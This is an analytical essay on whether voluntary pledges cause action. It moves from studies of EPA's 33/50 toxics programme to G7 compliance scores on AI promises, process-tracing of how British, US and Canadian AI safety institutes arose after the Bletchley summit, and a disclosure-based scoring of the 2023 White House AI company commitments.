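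Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, excluded both. She measured how plants' releases changed from before the programme to after it. According to Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, she found significant reductions in some industries and for some routes, such as air or water, but not in others. Resources mentions a study, presumably hers, that made the same exclusion and found that joining led to higher emissions. Gamper-Rabindran also warned that companies might have cut their releases by recycling more waste. The programme encouraged companies to produce less waste, but its totals left recycling out, so a company could hit its target without producing less.

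The ban would bias a comparison between joiners and non-joiners only if the two groups depended on the banned chemicals to different degrees. The ban can't explain the whole disagreement, because Bi and Khanna looked at the other 15 chemicals separately and still found an effect.

The effect of the Clean Air Act is harder to separate from that of the programme, because the Act covered the remaining chemicals too. GAO reported that EPA had picked chemicals due for regulation under the 1990 amendments so that companies in the programme could also earn credit for early cuts under the law. Another GAO report, *Toxic Substances*, describes a six-year extension for plants that reduced emissions before EPA proposed a standard. A company that wanted the extension had good reason both to join 33/50 and to cut its emissions, even if joining had no influence on the cuts.

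### Trends that started before the programme

Vidovic and Khanna (2007) challenged the 1999 result in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*. (This is Neha Khanna. Madhu Khanna wrote the papers with Damon and Bi.) They studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline from 1991 to 1995 was a trend independent of the programme.

The result depends on adjusting for cuts made before 1991 and for time effects. A time effect is a separate adjustment for each year that removes changes common to all firms. Without it, a decline shared by all firms can show up in a regression as an effect of joining, because firms count as joiners only in the later years, when releases were lower everywhere.

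But Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also allowed for time effects, and included 1989 and 1990 to capture earlier trends. They studied 319 firms from a broader set of industries and still found that the programme reduced pollution. They also found that regulators rewarded joiners with less scrutiny, although EPA had officially said that joining would not affect enforcement. If they are right, an unofficial bargain with regulators produced part of the apparent effect of firms' promises.

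Another approach is to compare chemicals instead of companies. Between 1988 and 1990, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 15 percent and those of other listed chemicals by 14 percent, so the earlier trends were nearly parallel. Over the next five years, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 47 percent (40 percent without the two ozone depleters) and those of the others by 25 percent. This is some of the better evidence that the programme had an effect. The comparison includes any spillover to companies that never joined, but also the effect of the Clean Air Act on the targeted chemicals. It would exaggerate the benefit if companies replaced targeted chemicals with other listed ones.

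### Who counts as having joined

EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of those had made a commitment. Treating all 5,832 as participants makes any effect look smaller. Across 12,463 plants, Bi and Khanna found that the annual rate of reduction was 35 percent higher at participating plants, mostly because of those that joined in the first year. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program on toxic releases* (2012), also reports a significantly faster reduction, and a weaker effect when participation is measured by company.

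Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also had data on which plants had committed, but reached the opposite conclusion, that participation made no difference. They compared 126 plants that had made a commitment with 1,908 that hadn't, all owned by companies that had joined the programme. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46 percent at the plants that had committed and by 43 percent at those that hadn't.

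Their results are less negative than this conclusion. Two of their three main models give an estimated cut of around 40 percent, but the 95 percent intervals run from a cut of more than 70 percent to a rise of nearly 30 percent. The third gives an even larger, statistically significant cut. The comparison group is also a problem. If a company kept its promise by cutting pollution at all its plants, the committed plants would look no better than the rest, even if the promise had caused every cut.

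The choice of sample matters as much as the choice of model. In the full EPA data, Vidovic and Khanna found that companies that joined cut their releases by 41.8 percent between 1991 and 1995, while those that did not join cut theirs by 30.4 percent. Among the 368 publicly traded companies in their main sample, non-joiners cut slightly more than joiners, by 43.6 percent against 42.4 percent. They therefore repeated the analysis with 8,583 plants, including those of companies that never joined, and again found no significant effect. When they also used Bi and Khanna's method, they found a weakly significant increase in emissions among participants.

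One of the instruments they used to correct for selection was the change in a plant's releases between 1988 and 1990. This is risky because plants that were already cutting quickly may have carried on doing so whether or not they joined. They controlled for the previous year's releases, which helps, but the two sides disagree about the earlier trend itself.

### What AI pledges lack

None of these studies supports crediting the programme with the whole 55 percent fall. Researchers still dispute whether firms that joined cut more than they otherwise would have, despite having data on thousands of plants from a compulsory register. The data on AI pledges are worse in nearly every respect.

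The biggest gap for AI commitments is the lack of a compulsory register like the one used to study 33/50. Vidovic and Khanna chose to study a programme that was already twenty years old because more recent ones relied on voluntary reports, which companies have an incentive to publish only when the results make them look good. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledge also rely on voluntary disclosure. Compulsory reporting produces figures even for companies that would rather not give any, though it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because plants estimated their own releases and often changed their methods from one year to the next.

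AI also has no common unit of measurement like the pounds used for chemical releases. Researchers studying 33/50 could add up releases of toluene across thousands of plants and weight each chemical by how poisonous it is. There is no agreed way to add up AI safety tests, which vary in difficulty and in what the company does with the results, so the number of tests could rise while each one became less demanding.

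The lack of measurements from before the first AI pledges is a problem here, as it was in the comparison with Article VIII. Even the three years of earlier data that the 33/50 researchers had, 1988 to 1990, were barely enough to show that joiners were already on a different path from other firms. The problem gets worse as pledges accumulate. Someone who used 2023 as the baseline for the September 2026 accord would credit it with everything companies did in response to the White House and Seoul commitments.

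Finally, EPA recorded which companies it invited, when it invited them, and which declined. Sponsors of AI pledges tend to announce only who signed. A dated list of the companies they approached would take almost no effort to keep, and would let researchers distinguish companies that refused from those nobody asked.

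## G7 compliance scores for promises on AI

There is no compulsory register of what governments do about AI like the one researchers used to study 33/50. For promises made at G7 summits, the nearest substitute is a yearly report card from the G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars and students at the University of Toronto. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. Its leaders meet once a year and publish long lists of commitments that are not legally binding.

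The group has scored these promises since 1996, and some leaders pay attention to the scores. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) quotes Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, saying in 2015 that Germany, with a score of 87 percent, "comes off pretty well".

### How the group scores a promise

The group's rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Analysts first split a summit's documents into individual promises. A statement qualifies if the leaders commit to a future action that is precise enough to measure, so "we will" usually counts and "we welcome" does not. Using this method, analysts counted 469 promises from the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, and 148 from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada.

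The group scored 20 promises from each of these summits. It looks for important promises from across the agenda, with some preference for those that governments can act on within a year and that can be checked against reliable information. This is sensible for a volunteer project, but it probably favours promises that are easy to keep and document. The score for Apulia's 20 promises is therefore a poor guide to how well governments kept the other 449.

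Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing almost nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages these scores and converts the result to a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

If seven members score +1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.88 and the percentage is 94. A member that partly keeps every promise still gets 50 percent, so the percentage tends to be higher than the share of promises that governments fully kept. The 2025 percentage was 80, but members earned +1 in 106 of 160 cases, or 66 percent. They earned 0 in 45 cases and −1 in nine.

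Analysts use public sources, starting with government press releases, then international organisations and major news outlets. If they find nothing after a full search, the member scores −1.

The Global Governance Program generally counts only actions taken after the summit. This is stricter than the yes-or-no scoring of companies on the 2023 White House pledge, where they could earn the point for something they already did before signing. But the program makes exceptions. A country that has already ratified a treaty gets full marks for a promise to ratify it, as long as it doesn't withdraw. Multi-year spending announced shortly before the summit also counts if a substantial part of the money is likely to be paid out afterwards.

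### The 2024 promise on AI and work

At Apulia, the leaders promised to try to make sure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The same passage listed three other aims for AI and work. The group treated the four as separate promises and scored only this one.

A member needed at least four "strong actions" for a score of +1. One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, earned a 0. A member scored −1 if it did less than that, or if it promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusion. Strong actions included retraining programmes, research on how AI will change work, and cooperation with other countries on regulating AI. Attending meetings, consulting unions and making supportive statements were weak actions. Seven members scored +1 and France scored 0, for an average of 94 percent.

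Rudolph and MacKellar list 27 dated items for Canada. They include a programme worth 200 million Canadian dollars to help smaller businesses adopt AI, a fund of up to 300 million to give them access to computing power, and a new AI safety institute. Another item is a grant to six technology companies around Ottawa whose products include drones for monitoring avalanches. Few of the items are about equal opportunities.

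France has 13 items, including the economy ministry's plan to train its staff in AI, a set of government AI challenges with the future of work as one theme, and a global AI summit in February 2025 whose side events also covered the future of work. The analyst concluded that France had taken only a few strong actions and had made no legal reform or significant financial commitment.

Germany scored +1 with 11 items, two fewer than France. One was the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act also applies in France but isn't on France's list. Another was Germany's support for a statement issued at the Paris summit, though France organised the summit and supported the statement too. Germany also put 8.3 million euros into a centre to help medium-sized companies use AI and co-hosted a conference on AI and labour markets, but the lists aren't convincing evidence that it did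 twice as well as France. Because the threshold is four strong actions, an analyst's view of whether one conference is strong or weak can move a country from 50 to 100 percent.

### Other AI promises and the overall results

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored two more promises that mention AI. Japan and the United States only partly kept the one on small firms, and Japan and the United Kingdom only partly kept the one on energy. (A third promise, on closing digital divides, came from the same AI statement but doesn't mention AI. It scored 94 percent.) Four older scores appear in Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, a paper by the group's director.

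| Summit | Promise, in short | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
| 2019 | Continue exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 | Aim to rally partners around a human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| 2023 | Have ministers set up a process to discuss generative AI | 100% |
| 2024 | Ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
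| 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

Kirton averages the first four at 92 percent and concludes that what G7 leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". Four promises are weak evidence for this, since the leaders made 32 on AI over those years. The two that scored 100 percent were to keep exploring a subject and to start a discussion. The promise on programmes to retrain workers scored lowest.

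The group's overall score across all subjects was 96 percent for 2023, 92 percent for 2024 and 80 percent for 2025. The group scores different promises each year, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that governments became less reliable. On three subjects where the promise barely changed between 2024 and 2025, scores held steady or rose. Digital divides stayed at 94 percent, border management stayed at 100, and action against migrant smugglers rose from 69 to 88. Much of the overall fall came from subjects not among the 20 scored in 2024, such as a roadmap for critical minerals markets (31 percent) and support for countries in debt (56 percent).

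The next round of scores will probably add little on AI. G7 leaders made 172 promises at the Evian summit in June 2026, but few were on AI itself (Kirton 2026, *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*).

### Actions that governments had already planned

A government can announce something after a summit that it decided on long before. Three actions that appear as evidence of compliance with a promise G7 leaders made at Apulia in June 2024 were planned before the summit. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 but had funded it in that April's budget. The EU had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The US Commerce Department published AI guidance in July 2024, on a timetable set by President Joe Biden's executive order 270 days earlier.

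The European Commission also launched a 55 million euro programme for degrees in AI and related fields on 4 July 2024, 19 days after the summit ended. Officials probably could not have designed and funded it in under three weeks. Analysts could reduce this problem by recording both when a government decided on an action and when it announced it.

The breadth of the promise adds to the problem, because governments of large economies now routinely fund AI companies, hold conferences on AI and sign agreements about it, and an analyst can plausibly connect much of this to opportunities at work. The list for the United States includes a subsidy for a South Korean company's semiconductor plant in Indiana and the new administration's repeal, in January 2025, of the executive order behind the July guidance. Under the scoring rules, cancelling earlier strong actions could earn a −1, but Rudolph and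 MacKellar judged that the deregulation hadn't reversed policies on inclusion, so the United States kept its +1.

According to the Global Governance Program's manual, a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still count as complying, and nobody can assume a promise caused an action without detailed process tracing. Apart from items about G7 meetings, Rudolph and MacKellar trace none of the actions they list for Canada or France back to the Apulia promise. The 94 percent score is a generous measure of compliance, not an estimate of the promise's effect.

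Estimating the promise's effect would require a comparison, such as scores for non-members on the same G7 promises. The group doesn't produce these, but it could. The G20 Research Group, a sister project at the same university, already scores South Korea on the promises of the G20, a larger club of major economies, and the manual that both groups use lists South Korean government sources. If South Korea also took four strong actions on AI and work in the year after Apulia, a +1 for Canada would be very weak evidence that the promise changed what Canada did. The group could also apply the same test to G7 members for the year before the summit to get a baseline.

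Both comparisons would need counts of actions, because the three-point scale stops at +1. A government that took five strong actions in the year before a summit and nine in the year after would score +1 both times, so comparing scores would miss the increase. In 2024, members already earned the maximum score in 134 of 160 cases and −1 only once.

### Did leaders promise only what they meant to do?

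In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned that high compliance may only reflect undemanding agreements. G7 promises seem prone to this problem, because all the members have to accept the text and their negotiators can find out what their own ministries have planned. The Global Governance Program may well be right that leaders would hardly spend so much time on promises they had no intention of keeping, but a leader can be sure of keeping a promise by choosing one that requires nothing new.

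The 2025 promise to "sustain investments" in AI programmes for small firms is a clear example, since a government can keep it by not cutting anything. It is part of a longer plan, the AI Adoption Roadmap. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a web page from Canada's industry ministry (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), says that G7 members shared "existing and planned" investments that align with the roadmap. The promise can't have created programmes that already existed, although it may have protected some of them from cuts.

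If Downs and colleagues are right, G7 members should comply less with more demanding promises, because nobody punishes them for breaking one. Kirton tested something close to this for the Global Governance Program's manual. He sorted the 20 promises from 2025 into ambitious ones, where governments say they will do more than before, and unambitious ones, where they say they will do no more. The ambitious promises averaged 78 percent on the interim scores and the unambitious ones 35 percent, which he calls perhaps paradoxical, but he had already halved the unambitious promises' scores to penalize their lack of ambition. Without that penalty, the unambitious promises averaged about 70 percent, 8 points below the ambitious ones. For 21 promises from 1996, the gap was 18 points, with no sign of a similar penalty.

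So ambitious promises did at least as well as the others, which is some evidence against Downs and colleagues. It's weak because Kirton measures ambition mostly by the verb, counting "adopt" as ambitious but not "sustain". The promise to adopt AI in energy systems is therefore ambitious on this measure, even if ministries and power companies were going to adopt AI anyway. Depth, as Downs and colleagues define it, depends on what governments would have done without the promise, which can't be determined from the wording.

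Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who thought that governments seldom break agreements on purpose. These scholars thought failures mostly come from vague text, a ministry's lack of money or staff, or change that takes longer than expected. If they are right, an agreement can help an already willing government by naming a task, someone to do it and a date. A promise that attracts only willing governments, as Article VIII may have done, could therefore still change what they do.

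The G7's record on AI offers some support for this reply. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders told their ministers to deliver a workplan on AI and energy by the end of the year. Kirton reports that the ministers produced one in Toronto on 30 and 31 October. They would have been very unlikely to write a joint G7 workplan on AI and energy without being asked, so the request almost certainly had an effect. But the demonstrable effect was the workplan itself, which consisted of 21 further commitments.

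Showing an effect on spending or regulation would require evidence from inside governments. The most persuasive document might be a ministry's request for money that cites the leaders' promise, especially if the finance ministry had rejected a similar request before the summit. Press releases rarely contain such evidence, and ministers have a reason to link a programme to a summit whether or not the summit influenced it.

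### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 also has a tracker for companies. In October 2023, its governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Italy launched a pilot of the tracker in July 2024, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with mostly rich members, now runs it. Participating companies report how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their reports. At the Apulia summit, the leaders promised to work on a brand to identify participating organisations.

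In this system, the company that signed the code supplies the evidence. It decides whether to report at all, and it can describe its strongest practices at length while saying little about the rest. If it doesn't report, it gets no equivalent of the −1 that a G7 member gets when analysts find nothing. The company may also have adopted a reported practice years before the code existed. The Toronto analysts make their own judgements, but they start from government press releases, so they too rely largely on evidence that the signer chose to publish.

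The company reports could become more useful if companies answer the same questions every year, because researchers could then compare answers from before and after the next pledge. For that they would need to know when each practice began, so the most valuable addition to the questionnaire would be a start date for every practice a company describes.

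## The Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and researches ways to reduce them. Britain announced the first one six days before the Bletchley Park summit opened in November 2023, and the United States announced the second on the opening day. Canada, Japan, South Korea and others followed in 2024.

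In the Bletchley declaration, governments resolved to develop "relevant public sector capability", so a signer that founded an institute kept that promise. A scorer like the G7 Research Group could give that government full marks without checking whether it had decided to found the institute before signing. There are too few institutes for matching or difference-in-differences to be much use, but researchers can use process tracing to study one decision at a time.

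There are four main explanations to test:

- **The summit caused the institute.** The government would not have founded it otherwise.
- **The summit fixed the date.** The government had already decided to found an institute and used the summit to announce it.
- **Domestic politics produced both.** Concern about AI at home led the government to support the summit and to found an institute.
- **The government copied another country's institute.**

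These explanations can overlap. A government might want an institute for domestic reasons, copy the design from abroad and announce the institute at a summit, so evidence for one explanation doesn't always count against the others.

### Four tests and their arithmetic

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four types of test by how passing or failing each one affects a hypothesis. The hypothesis could be, for example, that a summit caused a government to found an institute.

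A straw-in-the-wind test can slightly raise or lower confidence in an explanation. If a minister praises the summit while opening the institute, that is weak evidence that the summit led to the institute, because ministers tend to praise summits anyway.

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain possible. If the government approved the institute before anyone had proposed the summit, the summit can't have caused it. If approval came later, the summit could have caused it, but other explanations may also remain possible.

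A smoking-gun test can strongly confirm a hypothesis, but failing it weakens the hypothesis only slightly. For example, a cabinet paper recommending an institute because the prime minister needs something to announce at the summit would be strong evidence that the summit led to the institute. Failing to find one would mean little, since most cabinet papers are secret.

A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest. Single documents rarely do this, but a complete file on the decision might.

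The tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, as Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, points out. Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the summit mattered. She then finds evidence that is six times more likely if it mattered than if it didn't. Her odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. A sceptic who started at 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) would end at 6 to 9, or 40 percent, after seeing the same evidence.

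The table applies the rule to each test, starting from even odds. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the summit mattered | Chance if it didn't | Probability the summit mattered, if found | Probability, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
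| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

In a real case, nobody can measure what goes in the first two columns, so the entries are judgements. Writing them down at least lets a critic see which one to dispute.

Evaluators can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent pieces of evidence, each six times as likely if the summit mattered as if it didn't, would raise even odds that it mattered to 36 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. But if an official drafted a press release and a minister's letter from the same briefing, the two together are only slightly stronger evidence than either alone.

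### Announcements saved for summits

The most obvious evidence that the Bletchley summit mattered is that two governments announced AI safety institutes within a week of each other, just as the summit was starting. The strength of this evidence depends on how often governments wait for a summit to announce decisions they would have made anyway.

Suppose that when the summit causes a government to create an institute, the government has a 90 percent chance of announcing it within a given two-week period around the summit. If governments announced decisions the summit didn't cause at random times of year, the chance of such an announcement falling in the same two weeks would be about 4 percent. An announcement in that period would then be about 23 times likelier if the summit was the cause, and would raise the probability that it was from 50 percent to 96 percent.

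But governments like to have something to announce at a summit, so they may save suitable decisions for it. If 75 percent of the decisions they would have made anyway also fall in the two weeks, that timing is only 1.2 times as likely when the summit caused a decision as when it didn't. It would raise a 50 percent prior probability that the summit was the cause to about 55 percent.

In the week of the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the G7 issued its code of conduct for AI developers, both on 30 October. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), dated 1 November, states that the announcement "coincides with" Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to the summit. Companies also tend to publish shortly before a deadline.

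A government may save an announcement for a summit that had no effect on its decision. If the summit instead led it to open an institute a year early, that would be a real, though temporary, effect. Budgets, job advertisements and contracts are better than launch dates for telling these cases apart, because officials usually have to start on them well before a launch.

### Britain: a taskforce that came before the summit

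The British institute began as a taskforce that the government announced in March 2023 as part of a review of foreign and security policy. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, dated 24 April, announced its first funding. Ministers wanted the taskforce mainly to build up Britain's own AI capability and spread the use of AI through the economy, and they expected pilots in public services to start within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also said the taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of AI systems.

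The earliest event linked to the summit in these sources is a May meeting in Downing Street, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to a summit planned for November, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He also got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research "in the run up to" the summit as a key focus for the coming months.

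Sunak announced the institute on 26 October. A week later, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called it "an evolution" of the taskforce. The institute kept the taskforce's chair and researchers, while the work on public services and national capability stayed with Donelan's department. The government also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

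The claim that the summit caused Britain to set up and fund this team fails a hoop test, unless officials were already planning the summit by March. The claim that Britain copied another government also fails, because no other government had an institute to copy. The summit could still have caused the team's later shift to a narrower focus on safety and the later decision to make it permanent.

Preparations for a summit would help explain why safety research had become a key focus by June, since the hosts would want findings to present. But TIME also reports that Sunak questioned the three chief executives about a declaration they had signed comparing the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. Alarm at such warnings could have led him both to host a summit and to redirect the taskforce. If the June wording is twice as likely when the summit caused the change as when it didn't,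 the wording raises a prior probability of 50 percent that the summit was the cause to only 67 percent.

Ministers did not publicly credit the summit with making the team permanent. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) argued that only governments can test for risks to national security, and that they need to understand AI before they can regulate it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) presented the institute and the summit as separate parts of one plan, and said the steps Britain had already taken made the institute possible. These explanations are weak evidence, because a minister who wanted an institute mainly as a summit announcement would probably have given the same public reasons.

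The remaining explanation for Britain is that domestic politics produced the team and its first £100 million, and that the summit determined when the institute was announced. The summit may also have caused the promise of long-term funding, which is harder to dismiss as just renaming the existing team.

The first advice to ministers to make the taskforce permanent, along with the Treasury's reply, is most likely to settle how much the summit mattered to the institute. If officials recommended a permanent body in early spring, before planning for the summit began, the summit probably affected only the timing. If the Treasury refused to fund the team beyond 2025 and then reversed that decision because of the summit, the summit would deserve credit for the institute's long-term future. Britain normally opens government files after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until 2043.

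The summit also had a smaller effect that is much easier to establish. Countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the science of AI risk, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and the new institute housed the report's secretariat. The institute would very likely not have taken on this task without that agreement.

The institute outlasted the government that created it. Labour won the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Reich (2025), a former adviser to the American institute, said in the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that this looked like a rebranding with little change in substance. The institute's survival is some evidence that it was not just for show at the summit, but the new government may have kept it for reasons unrelated to why the old one founded it.

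### The United States: an institute two days after the order

*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, assigned most of the work that the American institute would later do. Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI and start developing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. NIST also had to help make testing environments available.

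Section 4.1 doesn't mention a new institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, published that day, describes NIST's new duties in some detail but doesn't mention one either. On Wednesday, officials announced an institute within NIST to do much the same work.

The fact that nobody mentioned an institute on Monday is very weak evidence that someone had the idea on Tuesday. Officials would have left it out if they had not yet decided on it or if they were saving the announcement for Bletchley.

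Raimondo's speech at the summit, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), is more informative because she also announced a consortium with universities, companies and non-profits, and promised a formal partnership with the British institute. Officials would have struggled to arrange all this in the two days after Biden signed the order, so they had probably settled on an institute before then, though perhaps not long before.

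She welcomed Britain's institute and said the United States would "create its own" to fulfil priorities of the order. Her statement is consistent with the United States having taken the institute's tasks from the order and the idea of an institute from Britain. NIST could have written guidelines and built testing environments without a new institute, so the order alone doesn't explain why the United States created one or gave it the same name as Britain's. But the two governments may have planned their institutes together, in which case neither simply copied the other.

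Reich gives a different origin, saying the Biden administration created the institute chiefly to run tests under the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House earlier in 2023. If he is right, non-binding commitments by companies helped create a government body. But Reich joined in April 2024, five months after the announcement, and said he had no direct insight into the negotiations with companies. TIME reports that the institute did not sign its first agreements for early access to models, with OpenAI and Anthropic, until August 2024. In its founding announcement, the Commerce Department tied the institute's work to the executive order and mentioned the companies' commitments only in passing.

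The budget suggests that the United States decided late to create its institute. Britain had funded its team six months before announcing its institute, while the American institute started with what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford University paid for Reich's post. He also said that Congress never authorised or funded the institute, but the claim about funding is too strong. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, four senators welcomed $10 million for it in the 2024 spending bill. The Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the amount as "up to" $10 million. If officials had planned the institute for a year, they would probably have requested a budget for it, although new bodies often start with money from other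 budgets.

Domestic politics best explains the US institute's work, and Britain's example best explains its name and form. The summit best explains its timing, but it is less clear whether NIST would have set up a separate institute without Bletchley.

The missing document is the earliest White House or Commerce Department memo proposing a US AI safety institute. If officials wrote it before they knew of Britain's plans, they didn't copy Britain. If it dates from October and lists possible announcements for Raimondo or Vice President Kamala Harris to make at Bletchley, it would be close to conclusive evidence that the summit prompted the institute. Early drafts of the executive order would also help. If the institute appeared in one draft and was later removed, officials were probably saving the announcement for the summit.

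President Trump repealed the executive order in January 2025, which removed the institute's stated purpose, but his administration kept the institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that year, and ExecutiveGov quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Reich thought the institute survived because its narrow focus on national security made it useful to both administrations.

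The US institute still had no law of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A tracker that recorded only whether the United States had an institute would give the country the same score in 2024 and 2026.

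### Canada: a budget before the launch

Canada's April 2024 budget set aside 50 million Canadian dollars for an AI safety institute, which opened seven months later. The budget came five weeks before the Seoul summit, where governments discussed cooperation between such institutes. The claim that the summit itself caused Canada to found its institute therefore fails a hoop test, although preparations for the summit may have encouraged the decision.

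Bletchley could also have influenced Canada's decision, because it took place more than five months before the budget. But the British and American institutes came before the budget too, so the dates can't separate the summit's influence from theirs. Canada gave its institute the same name as the British and American ones and a similar purpose, so it was probably following their example.

Attending Bletchley was clearly not enough to make a government found an institute. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration, but when an international network of institutes launched a year later, Reich counted only ten government members. Canada, one of the ten, had domestic reasons to join. Its government had introduced a bill to regulate AI in June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release and well before anyone was planning Bletchley.

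The best explanation for the Canadian institute's form is that Canada copied Britain's, and domestic interest in AI regulation helps explain why Canada was willing to fund one. The summit may still have had an effect, because it gave Britain an audience for its institute. To credit the summit, one would have to show that Canada would not have followed Britain's example if it had learned of the British institute some other way.

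The industry ministry's request for the money could change this conclusion. A request that cited talks at Bletchley would strengthen the case that the summit led to the institute, especially if the ministry had shown no earlier interest in one. A pre-November 2023 proposal for a similar testing body would instead suggest that domestic politics led to it.

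## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring companies on what they disclose

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises about AI at the White House. The White House (2023) announced a second group that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

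The promises come from a short White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and scored all 16 companies on each. The table gives the average score for each promise from the longer, online version of their study.

| Promise, in short | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to look for dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
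| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 50% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
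| Develop AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 | 35% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### From eight promises to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues took the wording of each indicator from the pledge. In the seventh promise, for example, companies promise to strengthen their trust and safety teams, contribute to research on AI safety, improve privacy and protect children, and each of these is a separate indicator. They scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores.

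A company passes an indicator if its own documents show that it did what that part of the pledge asks. The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports and policies that companies had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis because they thought it was fairer to let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. Two of the four researchers scored every indicator independently, and all four discussed any disagreements. Other assessments of AI companies use grades from expert panels or score the content of safety frameworks. Yes-or-no indicators are cruder than these methods, but outsiders can check them more easily.

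OpenAI came first with 25 passes out of 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta both got 67 percent. No other company got more than 53 percent, and Apple came last with four passes (13 percent).

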